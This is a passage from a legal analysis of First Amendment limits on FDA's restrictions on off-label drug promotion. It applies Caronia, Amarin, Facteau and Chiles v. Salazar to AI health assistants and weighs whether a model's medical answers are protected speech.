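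The judge then reviewed Amarin's proposed material for doctors and allowed 13 journal articles, a neutral summary of the trial, and statements that Vascepa lowered triglycerides in the new group. He also allowed Amarin to say that "supportive but not conclusive research shows" that certain omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of coronary heart disease. FDA already let sellers of chemically similar dietary supplements make the same claim to consumers. Amarin had to add that Vascepa should not replace a healthy diet or statins.

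The disclosures took almost as much work as the claims. Amarin had to state that FDA had not approved the new use, explain why, and describe the disappointing trials of other drugs. Engelmayer changed "benefit" to "benefit, if any" so that doctors would not assume there was one. He declined to approve a sentence about international treatment guidelines, partly because it sounded like advocacy. He also warned that these statements could become misleading as the science changed, and that Amarin was responsible for keeping them accurate.

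FDA and Amarin settled in March 2016. FDA agreed to be bound by the court's conclusions about Vascepa, and through 2020 Amarin could submit up to two new off-label communications a year for FDA's comments. The settlement applied only to Amarin and Vascepa, so other companies could not rely on it.

In 2018, Amarin reported that Vascepa had reduced serious cardiovascular events by about 25% in a large trial of high-risk patients, and FDA approved a related use the next year. Critics suspected that the mineral oil in the placebo had made the drug look better than it was. The cautious claim from 2015 held up reasonably well, but nobody could have known that in advance. Amarin had already started the trial when it sued, so the case provides little evidence about whether companies would begin such trials if they could promote a use without them.

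### Speech as evidence of intent

Other courts have accepted the argument that the *Caronia* majority rejected. In *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), a seller wanted to label saw palmetto, a plant extract, as a treatment for the symptoms of an enlarged prostate. Anyone could sell the extract as a dietary supplement, but a claim to treat disease made it an unapproved drug. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that FDA could infer the product's intended use from its label. Selling the extract with that label was therefore unlawful, so the First Amendment did not protect the claim.

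The *Caronia* majority distinguished *Whitaker* because FDA had approved Xyrem as a drug but not saw palmetto. Livingston replied that both products could lawfully be sold for some purposes but not others. Approval still matters in practice, because FDA has reviewed an approved drug's safety for at least one use, and doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others.

*Facteau* concerned Acclarent's Stratus, a medical device. William Facteau ran the company, and Patrick Fabian was its head of sales. FDA had cleared the device to hold a sinus open after surgery and moisten it with salt water, but according to *United States v. Facteau* (Lipez, 2023), Acclarent had designed it to release the steroid Kenalog. The holes in its small balloon suited the thick steroid, while salt water ran straight out. FDA refused to add other therapeutic fluids to the instructions without a new application. Acclarent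 started the necessary studies but never finished one, and sold $33.5 million worth of the devices from 2008 to 2011.

Acclarent taught its representatives to ask surgeons leading questions that would prompt them to ask about steroids. At a conference, staff on the American side of the company's booth avoided discussing steroids. They sent people who asked about the device's uses to the international side, where colleagues explained how to use it with the steroid Kenalog.

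The judge told the jury that it could not convict "based solely on truthful, non-misleading statements", but could consider such statements as evidence of intent. The jury acquitted Facteau and Fabian of fraud and conspiracy, and found that they had not intended to defraud or mislead anyone. It convicted them of ten misdemeanors for distributing an adulterated and misbranded device. The judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000.

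The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the convictions. It relied on *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent. The appeals court distinguished *Caronia* because the government also had evidence about the device's design, Acclarent's internal plans and its dealings with FDA. Unlike Caronia, a salesman whose job was to talk, the defendants were executives who made decisions about the product.

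Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Facteau* (2023) objects that the rules depend on the speech's content, its viewpoint and the speaker. The defendant Facteau made a related argument about FDA's guidance, which protects answers to unsolicited questions but not sales pitches. Because the defendants had not properly raised this argument at trial, the court reviewed it under a standard that favored the government. It found no clear error, reasoning that the guidance protects some speech from use as evidence and burdens none. Another court could still take the argument more seriously.

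The Food and Drug Law Institute's *U.S. v. Facteau* traces the government's recovery to the earlier *United States v. Vascular Solutions*. The government won the legal argument in that case, but a jury acquitted the company and its chief executive in 2016. Facteau and Fabian asked the Supreme Court to review their convictions, and the Justice Department opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues). The Court does not appear to have ruled on the question since.

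### FDA's defense of its rules

In January 2017, FDA published a memorandum that set out the interests behind its limits on off-label promotion. These included encouraging trials, protecting patients from unsafe or useless treatments, preventing fraud and bias, keeping health spending away from ineffective products, and preserving people's willingness to join clinical trials. FDA also recognized interests that weigh against the limits, such as helping doctors and patients make informed decisions when no approved treatment works. It considered alternatives to the limits, including several from *Caronia*, and doubted that any would protect all these interests.

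Citeline's *First Amendment Does Not Block Off-Label Enforcement Actions, FDA Reiterates* reports that the agency cited new court rulings and studies of side effects from off-label use. The FDA's memorandum addresses a weakness in the government's defense of Caronia's conviction, in which the government dismissed alternatives to restricting speech without evidence. But courts do not have to accept what an agency says it needs, and the more interests an agency lists, the easier it is to find one that any given limit serves.

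FDA has since called its recent guidance on off-label communications "speech-enabling", according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Discourages Off-Label Guidance Suits as Challenges To Entire Approval Authority*. That description is persuasive if the government could otherwise lawfully use all of a company's off-label statements as evidence. But if *Amarin* is right that truthful promotion cannot be the crime, a company should not need FDA's permission for it.

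### Where the courts agree and where they differ

The table compares the New York decisions with the Boston one.

| Question | *Caronia* and *Amarin* | *Facteau* |
|---|---|---|
| May the government punish false or misleading promotion? | Yes | Yes |
| Is truthful promotion alone enough for a conviction? | No | No, under the instruction the court upheld |
| May truthful promotion help to prove intended use? | *Caronia* assumed so without deciding; *Amarin* accepted it | Yes |
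| What else must the government show? | Under *Amarin*, some act of promotion other than truthful speech, such as paying doctors to prescribe | That the company distributed the product for a use FDA had not cleared |

The main disagreement is in the last row. Every drug company distributes its product, so if distribution is the criminal act and truthful statements can prove the intent, the government can prosecute almost any company that promotes an unapproved use. FDA made this argument in *Amarin*, and Engelmayer rejected it. The Boston court did not have to accept it, because it had so much other evidence.

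Novo Nordisk's assistant would fall between these cases. An Ozempic pen is the same whether a patient uses it to treat diabetes or to drink less, so prosecutors could not point to its design as they could to the holes in Acclarent's balloon. They would have the system prompt, test results and emails about the assistant's purpose. A prompt that told the model to ask about drinking would closely resemble Acclarent's leading questions. If the assistant refused to discuss alcohol but linked to a second Novo Nordisk chatbot that discussed it, the arrangement would resemble the two sides of the conference booth.

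If the prompt excluded alcohol and the assistant gave an accurate answer anyway, the government would have little evidence beyond the answer itself, and the case would be closer to *Caronia*. Patients across the country could use the assistant, so the government might be able to choose a court outside New York.

### Is an answer to a patient commercial speech?

*Central Hudson* applies only to commercial speech. The clearest example is an advertisement that offers a product at a price, and an answer about a clinical trial does not do that. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a condom maker wanted to mail pamphlets about preventing sexually transmitted disease. The Supreme Court treated them as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to a product, and served the company's economic interests. No single factor was enough, and the pamphlets' educational content did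 not change that classification. The Court still struck down the federal ban on mailing them.

An answer from Novo Nordisk's assistant about semaglutide and drinking would probably be commercial speech too. It would name the company's drug, could increase sales, and would appear in a chat window the company built to attract customers. The company could argue that the patient asked the question and that the answer only reported a trial. That argument would be stronger if the assistant were run by the company's medical staff and had no link to buy anything than if it were on the Ozempic home page.

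Adding general health advice to a sales pitch would do little to increase the pitch's First Amendment protection. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), a company sold housewares at parties in college dormitories and also gave students tips on running a home. The Supreme Court held that the sales talk was still commercial speech because nothing forced the company to combine the two. But if the assistant told a patient with withdrawal symptoms to call 911, that answer would probably have full protection because it would not propose a sale.

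If the same paragraph about the Copenhagen trial came from a hospital that does not sell semaglutide, it would probably not be commercial speech. Newspapers also charge for subscriptions, so a consumer app's subscription fee would not make the paragraph an advertisement. A telehealth app that sold semaglutide would be much closer to Novo Nordisk. First Amendment doctrine therefore already treats deployers differently, and gives the government more room to restrict one that sells the drug.

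This makes a uniform rule harder to defend than it may seem. If FDA banned all health assistants from discussing off-label uses, no one could accuse it of singling out drug companies, but the ban would also cover hospitals and independent apps, whose answers have stronger protection. Livingston similarly noted in *Caronia* that a ban covering more speakers would probably fail *Central Hudson*'s fourth step.

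Drug companies may look for stronger protection in *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided on March 31, 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains that the Court required strict scrutiny for a Colorado law that regulated counselors' talk therapy by viewpoint. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) expects the decision to affect other laws on medical practice. A company could argue that FDA also discriminates by viewpoint, since the company may say that semaglutide is unproven for reducing drinking but not that it works. However, Chiles was a counselor talking to clients, not a manufacturer promoting a product, and the decision does not remove the government's argument that speech can prove intent. *SCOTUS to Colorado*, from the technology industry group NetChoice, welcomes the ruling but says it clarified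 existing doctrine without changing it.

### Truthful answers when the wording varies

Engelmayer could judge Amarin's claims because their wording was fixed. He read each sentence, heard FDA's objections and changed individual words. An AI assistant might describe the same trial in many ways, so approval of one answer would not cover the next.

An assistant modeled on the *Amarin* order might tell the patient: "FDA has not approved Ozempic for alcohol use disorder. It has approved other medicines for this disorder. In a 26-week trial of 108 adults with obesity, all of whom were offered therapy, semaglutide reduced heavy drinking by about four days a month more than a placebo did. The trial excluded people with diabetes, and its target dose was above the maximum for Ozempic. Please talk to your doctor before changing anything."

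Without the third sentence, a patient with diabetes could think that the trial had tested the drug in people like them, even though every remaining word would be true. The answer would be shorter and easier to read, but it might lose its First Amendment protection, because in *Amarin* Engelmayer gave one-sided and incomplete statements as examples of misleading speech. If 0.5% of 100,000 answers left out the sentence, 500 patients would receive the misleading version.

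*Caronia* and *Amarin* would not protect those 500 answers merely because the other 99,500 were accurate. Good intentions would not be a complete defense either, since misdemeanor misbranding does not require intent to mislead. FDA might still decide not to prosecute because the error rate was low, or a judge might impose a smaller penalty. The low error rate would also help the company show that it had not planned the errors.

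Engelmayer warned that a company that lets its sales force talk to doctors "unscripted" about off-label uses risks prosecution if they mislead someone. A language model's answers are unscripted by design, so the Court's 1976 assumption that sellers can check their claims before making them does not hold for text that nobody at the company reads in advance. This gives the government a reason to insist on testing and companies a reason to use pre-written answers for questions about unapproved uses.

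Answers also go out of date. When the Department of Veterans Affairs publishes its trial of semaglutide, an answer that mentions only earlier studies could immediately become misleading. Amarin could withdraw a leaflet, but a company with an assistant would have to update its sources and check that the model no longer relied on what it had learned in training.

### From doctors to patients

Caronia was talking to a doctor, and Amarin asked only for permission to talk to doctors. Both courts relied on doctors' ability to judge evidence. *Sorrell* likewise called them "sophisticated and experienced" customers. It is therefore uncertain whether a company may make the same truthful claims to patients.

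Some of the reasoning extends to consumers. The *Caronia* majority wrote that the ban interfered with "physicians and patients", and its holding does not mention the audience. The right to receive commercial information began with ordinary consumers in Virginia. FDA let supplement sellers make the heart disease claim to the public, although it wanted to stop Amarin from making it to doctors. A patient who reads about semaglutide still needs a prescription, although doctors grant many requests for advertised drugs.

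But Virginia's consumers wanted to compare prices, which is much easier than judging a trial. Whether a statement is misleading depends partly on whether its audience can evaluate it. A doctor would probably notice that the trial had only 108 participants and excluded people with diabetes, while a patient might remember only that the drug worked. Livingston thought that a right to promote any use directly to patients could make the whole federal drug law unconstitutional.

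A court could resolve this without denying patients any right to the information. It could apply *Central Hudson* to both audiences but require clearer wording and more context for patients. *Facteau* also offers some protection for answers to patients. The Boston court noted that when a physician or patient asks about an off-label use "unbidden", a truthful reply does not inherently suggest that the company intends that use. This reasoning would help an assistant that merely answered the question in the example, but not one that had raised the subject itself.

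### When the government may require disclosures

Requiring a company to add facts restricts its speech less than forbidding it to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could punish him for this omission. A state may require an advertiser to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

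This test is much easier for the government to pass than *Central Hudson*. FDA could probably require Novo Nordisk's assistant to state that Ozempic is not approved for alcohol use disorder. It could probably also require the assistant to give basic facts about any trial it cites, such as the trial's size and whom it excluded. The company's software could display some of this text, so those disclosures would not depend on the model.

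A duty to mention naltrexone would be harder to defend, because it concerns other companies' products. In 2018, the Supreme Court blocked a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion, that the clinics did not offer. Naltrexone's approval is far less controversial than abortion, but a drug company could still object to being required to advertise its competitors. A more general statement that approved medicines exist and a doctor can explain them would carry less legal risk and still help the patient.

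Some doctors fear that courts will weaken even ordinary drug disclosures. Jerry Avorn of Harvard Medical School warned that companies could use recent free-speech rulings to resist publishing unfavorable facts about their medicines (Sullivan, 2023, *High-profile court decisions may undercut FDA's ability to keep drugmakers truthful*). If courts struck down both bans and disclosure requirements, FDA would mainly have to prove after the fact that particular statements had misled people.

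To replace a ban, disclosures also have to work. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on how often people chose sponsored books. FDA could run a similar experiment with an Ozempic assistant, showing the disclosures to only some patients, then asking all of them what the Copenhagen trial had shown and whether it applied to them. If patients misunderstood the trial even with clear disclosures, the government would have better evidence for a stricter limit than it had in *Caronia*.

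## Is a model's medical answer protected speech, and whose?

Alfred Caronia chose his own words, and Amarin submitted each of its sentences to a judge. But when an assistant tells the patient what semaglutide might do for their drinking, nobody at the drug company, the hospital or the app company has chosen the words. Some scholars conclude that the answer is nobody's speech, so the government may regulate it fairly freely. Others think the patient's right to receive information protects it, whoever counts as the speaker. The Supreme Court has not settled this, although in March 2026 it gave strong protection to what a human counselor tells clients.

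### Who might be speaking

A model has no constitutional rights under current law, but the people who make and use it do. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) compares a model developer to a newspaper publisher, who shapes the coverage by hiring reporters and setting procedures. The developer chooses the training data and uses human ratings to encourage some answers and discourage others. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson admit that this argument may extend protection too far, because a company also influences its speech by hiring and firing people, and the First Amendment does not protect every such decision.

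Peter Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, rejects the comparison in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that people communicate through software only if they have a message and work to get it across. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state, has to keep even the random events consistent with the game's theme, whereas the developer of a general model wants it to be able to discuss anything. GPT-4 can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have nothing to say. He also argues that training a model to be kind does not make its outputs the developer's speech, just as a well-brought-up child's "I love Aunt Jennifer" is not a statement by her mother.

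Salib's argument is convincing for rootworms and for most of what a model might say about the Copenhagen trial. It is weaker where a developer has decided what the model should tell people. If Claude follows Anthropic's rule on emergencies and tells a patient in alcohol withdrawal to call 911, the advice comes from Anthropic even if Claude generated the wording.

Other scholars reach Salib's conclusion with different arguments. Lawfare describes an argument by Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy that a model's output lacks "speech certainty", because no human knows what the output will be when the model generates it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models do not intend to communicate. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) proposes that courts instead look for a human link, by asking how much of the training data people wrote and how much their prompts shape the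 results. Mwafulirwa thinks current chatbots pass that test. But training data links the output to millions of writers who were not answering this patient.

The user is a less likely speaker. The law professor Cass Sunstein regards AI as the user's instrument, so a ban on certain outputs restricts the person who asked for them. Salib replies that someone who asks a friend for a haiku about fettuccine is the poem's audience, not its author. The patient who asks about semaglutide is likewise an audience, because they want to learn something new. If they posted the answer in a support group, the post would be their own speech.

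### The right to receive an answer

Volokh and colleagues rely mainly on listeners' rights. The First Amendment protects Americans' interest in reading a work even if its author is dead, like Aristotle, or may have no rights in the United States, like a foreign propagandist. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it. Volokh and colleagues argue that readers may likewise receive a model's answers about abortion, climate change or, by extension, semaglutide.

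Salib accepts that listeners have rights but thinks those rights are weak when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist speak. The Supreme Court acknowledged their interest but let the government refuse him entry for a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), it upheld a California rule that kept journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face. Under the *Mandel* standard, a state could forbid many medical answers if it had a genuine reason, such as preventing overdoses.

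Sunstein objects that *Kleindienst* depended on the government's special power over immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Court protected a foreign union organizer who already lived in the United States and therefore had speech rights. *Bridges* shows that a speaker's rights matter even in immigration cases, but not that listeners' rights are weak everywhere else. *Pell* doesn't show that either, because it concerned prisons, where the government also has unusual authority. A patient reading an answer at home is more like the person waiting for mail in *Lamont*. Salib reads *Lamont* as a privacy case because the law made readers of propaganda identify themselves, but the Court based its decision on the addressee's First Amendment rights.

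*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes a different objection, that hearing a noise, such as a tree falling, does not make it speech. The comparison suits random text better than a medical answer, because developers train models to produce answers that people can understand and use. The dispute was still open in April 2026, when The Volokh Conspiracy published the introduction to Evelyn Aswad's article on AI output and international free-speech law in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026).

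The choice between these views matters most for false answers. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, points out that protecting AI output would not legalize defamation. However, the First Amendment often requires proof of fault before the government may punish a person's false statement. If the same rules applied to an assistant that gave the wrong dose of semaglutide, a state might have to show that someone at the company was at least careless. Under Salib's view, the state would need only a legitimate reason to prevent such errors, since the main value of listening is to learn what is true.

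### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court in Florida considered these arguments in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI characters. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words.

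In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video games and other protected media but, in her view, had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She also allowed product liability claims over the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

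Meetali Jain founded the Tech Justice Law Project, which brought the suit. Jain distinguishes words from speech and thinks only speech deserves First Amendment protection, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Judge Conway did not go that far, and her order left the company free to raise the issue again with more evidence. The order does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

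### A deployer that wrote the prompt but not the answer

Volokh and colleagues say it may be hard to decide whether a deployer's rights extend to text that nobody could predict. They think a model may convey people's ideas when a small group carefully shapes it to do so. Salib doubts that prompts give anyone that much control, because even a very detailed prompt narrows the possible answers only modestly. He makes an exception for a model that repeats text word for word, and accepts that people adopt an answer as their own when they read and then publish it.

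These points suggest a rough scale for how strongly the hospital in the semaglutide example can claim its assistant's answers as its own speech. A pre-written reply about alcohol withdrawal is the hospital's speech, and so is an answer that a nurse reads and sends. If the hospital uses the system prompt to instruct the model to mention that approved medicines exist for alcohol use disorder, it has chosen the point but not the wording, much as a company does when it briefs a spokesperson. The hospital has the weakest claim to an unprompted remark about the Copenhagen trial that the model composed from its training.

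If a drug company such as Novo Nordisk argued that a model's answer about an unapproved use was its own speech, it could invoke *Amarin*, but it would also be admitting that it had told a patient about that use. If it argued instead that nobody chose the words, it would weaken its claim to be a speaker. The government is less constrained, because it can hold a company responsible for what its product does without conceding that the product speaks, just as car makers are responsible for faulty brakes.

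A hospital may be able to claim speech protection even if it isn't the speaker. Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights as listeners, and a hospital could try to do the same for its patients. Its protection would then depend on how strong those rights are, and who wrote the system prompt would matter much less.

### Professional speech and *NIFLA v. Becerra*

If a court treated an answer from a hospital's AI assistant as speech, the state might argue that it has always regulated what doctors tell patients. Some appeals courts used to accept a version of this argument and reviewed limits on "professional speech" less strictly than limits on other speech.

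The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the case about the notices California required in licensed pregnancy clinics. California also required unlicensed clinics to disclose that they had no medical license. The Court ruled 5–4 against both requirements and found no persuasive reason to treat professional speech as a separate category.

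The Court did recognize two situations in which the government may regulate professionals' speech more easily. The government may require factual disclosures in commercial speech, as in *Zauderer*. It may also regulate conduct even if that incidentally affects speech. For example, a surgeon has to explain an operation's risks because operating without the patient's informed consent would be an assault. Neither exception depends on the speaker having a license.

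### *Chiles v. Salazar*

Kaley Chiles is a licensed mental health counselor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy. Some of her young clients are content with their sexual orientation or gender identity and want help with other problems. Others want to reduce unwanted attractions or feel more at ease with their bodies. In 2019, Colorado banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The law still let them offer acceptance and support, and help someone through a gender transition. Counselors who broke the law could be fined, put on probation or lose their license.

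Two lower courts treated the ban as a regulation of medical treatment that affected speech only incidentally. They therefore asked only whether the ban was rationally related to a legitimate purpose, the easiest test for a state to pass. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that this test was too weak.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, started from the fact that Chiles only talks with her clients. Calling her words a "treatment," he reasoned, could not make them conduct. He drew on *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the state used a law against disturbing the peace, which mostly covered conduct, to punish a man for the slogan on his jacket. Colorado's ban also favored one viewpoint, because it let Chiles help a gay client accept his orientation but not try to change it. The Court regards viewpoint discrimination as an especially serious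 violation, so passing the easiest test or intermediate scrutiny would not be enough to uphold the ban.

Neither *NIFLA* exception applied, because Colorado was silencing a view rather than requiring a factual disclosure, and the ban as applied to Chiles was not tied to any separate conduct. The majority also rejected an argument from history, since licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for a profession, not its members' opinions. It added that, on Colorado's reasoning, a state could have banned counselors from affirming gay clients when psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder.

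Colorado compared its ban to malpractice law, which also penalizes bad advice. Gorsuch replied that malpractice law leaves more room for speech because a plaintiff has to prove that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury. Under the ban, Colorado could punish a counselor without showing that anyone had been hurt. Malpractice law also sometimes lets patients agree to unconventional care.

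The Supreme Court sent the case over Colorado's ban back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test, though some commentators write that it invalidated the ban. In *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*, Howe (2026) reads the opinion as a strong hint that the ban will fail.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote separately about laws that restrict a subject without favoring one side. She noted that rules for doctors' and counselors' offices often refer to what professionals say, and that many create little risk that the state is suppressing ideas. Courts might therefore review them less strictly, but she left that question for another case.

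Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that Colorado was regulating a harmful treatment and that it should not matter whether a professional delivers substandard care with words or a scalpel. In her view, medical standards always favor some viewpoints over others. For example, a state may stop a dietitian from telling a patient with anorexia to eat less, even though it lets the dietitian say the opposite. Jackson therefore also took a narrower view of listeners' rights. She reasoned that patients cannot sort through every medical opinion themselves, so only information about treatments within the standard of care serves their interests.

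Jackson's dietitian example is difficult for the majority, which does not explain how a state could forbid such advice in advance. A court might uphold a ban even under strict scrutiny because the advice is so clearly dangerous. But Jackson's account of what patients need does not fit the semaglutide example. Doctors have not settled whether the drug should be used to treat alcohol use disorder, and a patient can benefit from learning that the trials exist. Jackson would protect a professional's general remarks about such research, but in a conversation about one patient's prescription, those remarks are hard to separate from treatment.

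### What *Chiles* leaves to the states

In *Conversion therapy and professional speech*, the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky accuses the Court of deciding these cases by whether it likes the regulation. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court let Pennsylvania require doctors to give patients information about abortion and its alternatives. In *NIFLA*, it stopped California from requiring notices that abortion was available. Chemerinsky sees little that reconciles the two rulings except that opponents of abortion won both. The informed-consent exception explains part of the difference, since Pennsylvania's rule applied before a procedure and California's notices were not tied to one. That explanation is less convincing for information unrelated to the patient's health, which the Court in *Casey* also allowed Pennsylvania to require.

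Chemerinsky also thinks states should be able to prevent harm without waiting for an injured patient to sue. He doubts that malpractice suits are a secure alternative, because the Court has limited civil liability for speech since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). But that case restricted libel suits by public officials, and the *Chiles* majority treated malpractice law as acceptable. Chemerinsky also objects to Kagan's approach, because the Court has applied strict scrutiny to laws that single out a subject without taking sides, such as a town's rules that treated political and directional signs differently.

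Notice & Comment's *Chiles v. Salazar* argues that licensing boards can probably still discipline a therapist whose words harm a particular patient. It predicts that malpractice verdicts will be inconsistent and suggests that insurers could set the rules by refusing to cover risky practices or charging more for them. Insurers could do the same for hospitals that deploy AI assistants. For example, an insurer might require a test for alcohol withdrawal even if no state did.

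NetChoice reads the ruling as a warning to states that mandate disclosures or prohibit certain AI outputs. It expects states to defend such laws as regulation of business conduct, and argues that *Chiles* rules out that defense. NetChoice is right that a state cannot avoid the First Amendment by relabeling speech as conduct. But Chiles is a person who chooses what to say, and her case did not raise the question that Judge Conway left open. NetChoice's objection to disclosures also goes further than the opinion, which kept the exception for factual information in commercial speech.

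### Three kinds of AI rule

The table compares how three rules would probably fare if Salib is right and if courts fully protect the user's right to receive an answer.

| Rule | If the output is nobody's speech | If listeners have full protection |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot may not claim to hold a medical license | Valid | Probably valid, as a rule against deception |
| AI may not provide therapy | Probably valid | Doubtful |
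| A chatbot must disclose that it is not a licensed professional | Valid | Probably valid if the notice is short and the need for it is real |

A false claim to be a doctor resembles fraud, which the government has long been able to punish. Falsehood alone would not be enough, because in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. But someone who seeks medical help and receives a made-up license number may rely on it, as Pennsylvania fears in its suit against Character.AI. A rule against such claims also doesn't restrict the medical content of an answer. It would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge if a state applied it to an obviously fictional doctor in an interactive story, or to any answer that merely sounded authoritative.

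A ban on AI therapy, like the one in Illinois, restricts far more. If talk therapy is speech when Chiles provides it, the same conversation with a model is at least something a listener may want to hear. Illinois has two good replies. Its ban applies whatever view the AI's output expresses, so it is the kind of law on which Kagan reserved judgment. It also regulates who is qualified to provide therapy, as the majority said licensing laws traditionally have. However, strict scrutiny would require Illinois to explain why narrower rules, such as mandatory testing for suicide risk, would not work. A law that let AI affirm a teenager's gender identity but not question it, or the reverse, would have the same defect as Colorado's.

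R Street, a think tank that favors limited regulation, argues that AI only exchanges information and performs no medical work, so states may not stop people from discussing their health with it. It cites *Hines v. Pardue*, in which a court ruled for a veterinarian whom Texas had barred from advising pet owners online without first examining their animals. It also criticizes a North Carolina proposal to require a license for chatbots that deal substantially with health information. The proposal would cover general advice as well as personal treatment plans, which makes it hard to defend as narrow. But Hines was a trained veterinarian, so his case offers little guidance on whether a state may require evidence that an untested product is competent.

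The disclosure rule looks the safest, and Volokh and colleagues accept that giving listeners more information may fit well with their rights. But it still carries some risk after *NIFLA*, which concerned a California notice for unlicensed clinics that was much like a chatbot's statement that it is not a doctor. The Court objected that the state had not shown a real problem and that the notice was too burdensome, since in some advertisements it could have taken up more space than the clinic's own message. A state that required one sentence at the start of a chat would have a stronger case, particularly if it could show that chatbots had misled users. Its case would be much weaker if it made a hospital's assistant recite the state's opinion of a disputed treatment.

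### Does the decision-support exemption regulate content?

Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, has examined in the *Journal of Free Speech Law* whether the exemption for clinical decision support regulates content. Whether device rules apply to software depends partly on what it tells people and whether they are health professionals or patients.

On that description, the law looks like a limit on speech, and a demanding one, because a company may have to get the FDA's permission before its software can give any answers. Requiring such permission for a book would almost certainly be unconstitutional. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable after two people relied on its mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants.

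FDA could answer that it regulates how a product performs, not the opinions in its output. Software that recommends semaglutide and software that advises against it face the same conditions, so the exemption does not discriminate by viewpoint. In the mushroom case, the court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. UpDoc's insulin doses are closer to the charts because a patient follows the number without weighing an argument, and FDA can test whether the number is right.

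This defense is weaker for a general assistant that discusses the evidence for a drug and leaves the choice to the patient. After *Chiles*, FDA could not rely on device law mostly regulating pacemakers and scanners, because a court would ask how the law affects this particular software. FDA would have a stronger case if it concentrated on personal instructions that could injure someone, such as a change of dose, and did not regulate summaries of research.

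A company that won such a case might gain little. If a court found it unconstitutional to treat doctors' software differently from patients' software, it could extend the exemption to patients' software, but it could instead strike down the exemption and leave both subject to device rules.

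## Should the limits depend on the deployer?

Even if courts strike down some limits on health assistants, Congress, FDA and the model developers could still choose among several kinds of rule. A *single standard* would hold every deployer to the same rules. *Role-based limits* would depend on the deployer's interests and duties. *Risk-based limits* would depend on who reads the answer and how badly a mistake could hurt them. A *protected minimum* would guarantee users a few things that no deployer could remove and leave everything else to role-based limits.

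### A single standard

The result of the Copenhagen trial is the same whether Novo Nordisk or a hospital reports it. If an answer is accurate and includes the trial's weaknesses, a patient seems to gain nothing from hearing it only from the hospital. Novo Nordisk may also know more than anyone else about semaglutide's side effects. The majority in *Caronia* reasoned similarly when it objected that doctors and academics could say what a manufacturer could not. A regulator would also find a single standard easier to apply, because it would not have to work out who had paid for an assistant or influenced its instructions.

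The main problem is that a company's interests usually affect which facts it presents more than whether those facts are true. Novo Nordisk's assistant could accurately describe the Copenhagen trial and leave out the Colorado one, in which semaglutide failed on the main outcome. Requiring complete answers would help, but someone would have to decide what a complete answer includes. Patients also can't check most medical claims themselves, so they have good reason to care who makes them.

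### Role-based limits

US drug law already limits manufacturers more than doctors, partly because doctors have a duty to their patients. Research suggests that commercial interests can affect advice even when the adviser has such a duty. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a systematic review of research up to July 2016, covers 19 studies of sales visits, gifts and industry-funded courses. Fifteen linked these contacts to problems such as inappropriately high prescribing or lower prescribing quality. None of the studies measured effects on patients' health.

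A 2026 review, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, found that doctors who received industry payments prescribed more opioids and other painkillers. Eight of its studies compared doctors by how much or how often companies paid them, and doctors who were paid more, or more often, tended to prescribe more. Even small payments were linked to more prescribing. However, companies may choose to pay doctors who already prescribe heavily, which would produce the same pattern even if the payments changed nothing.

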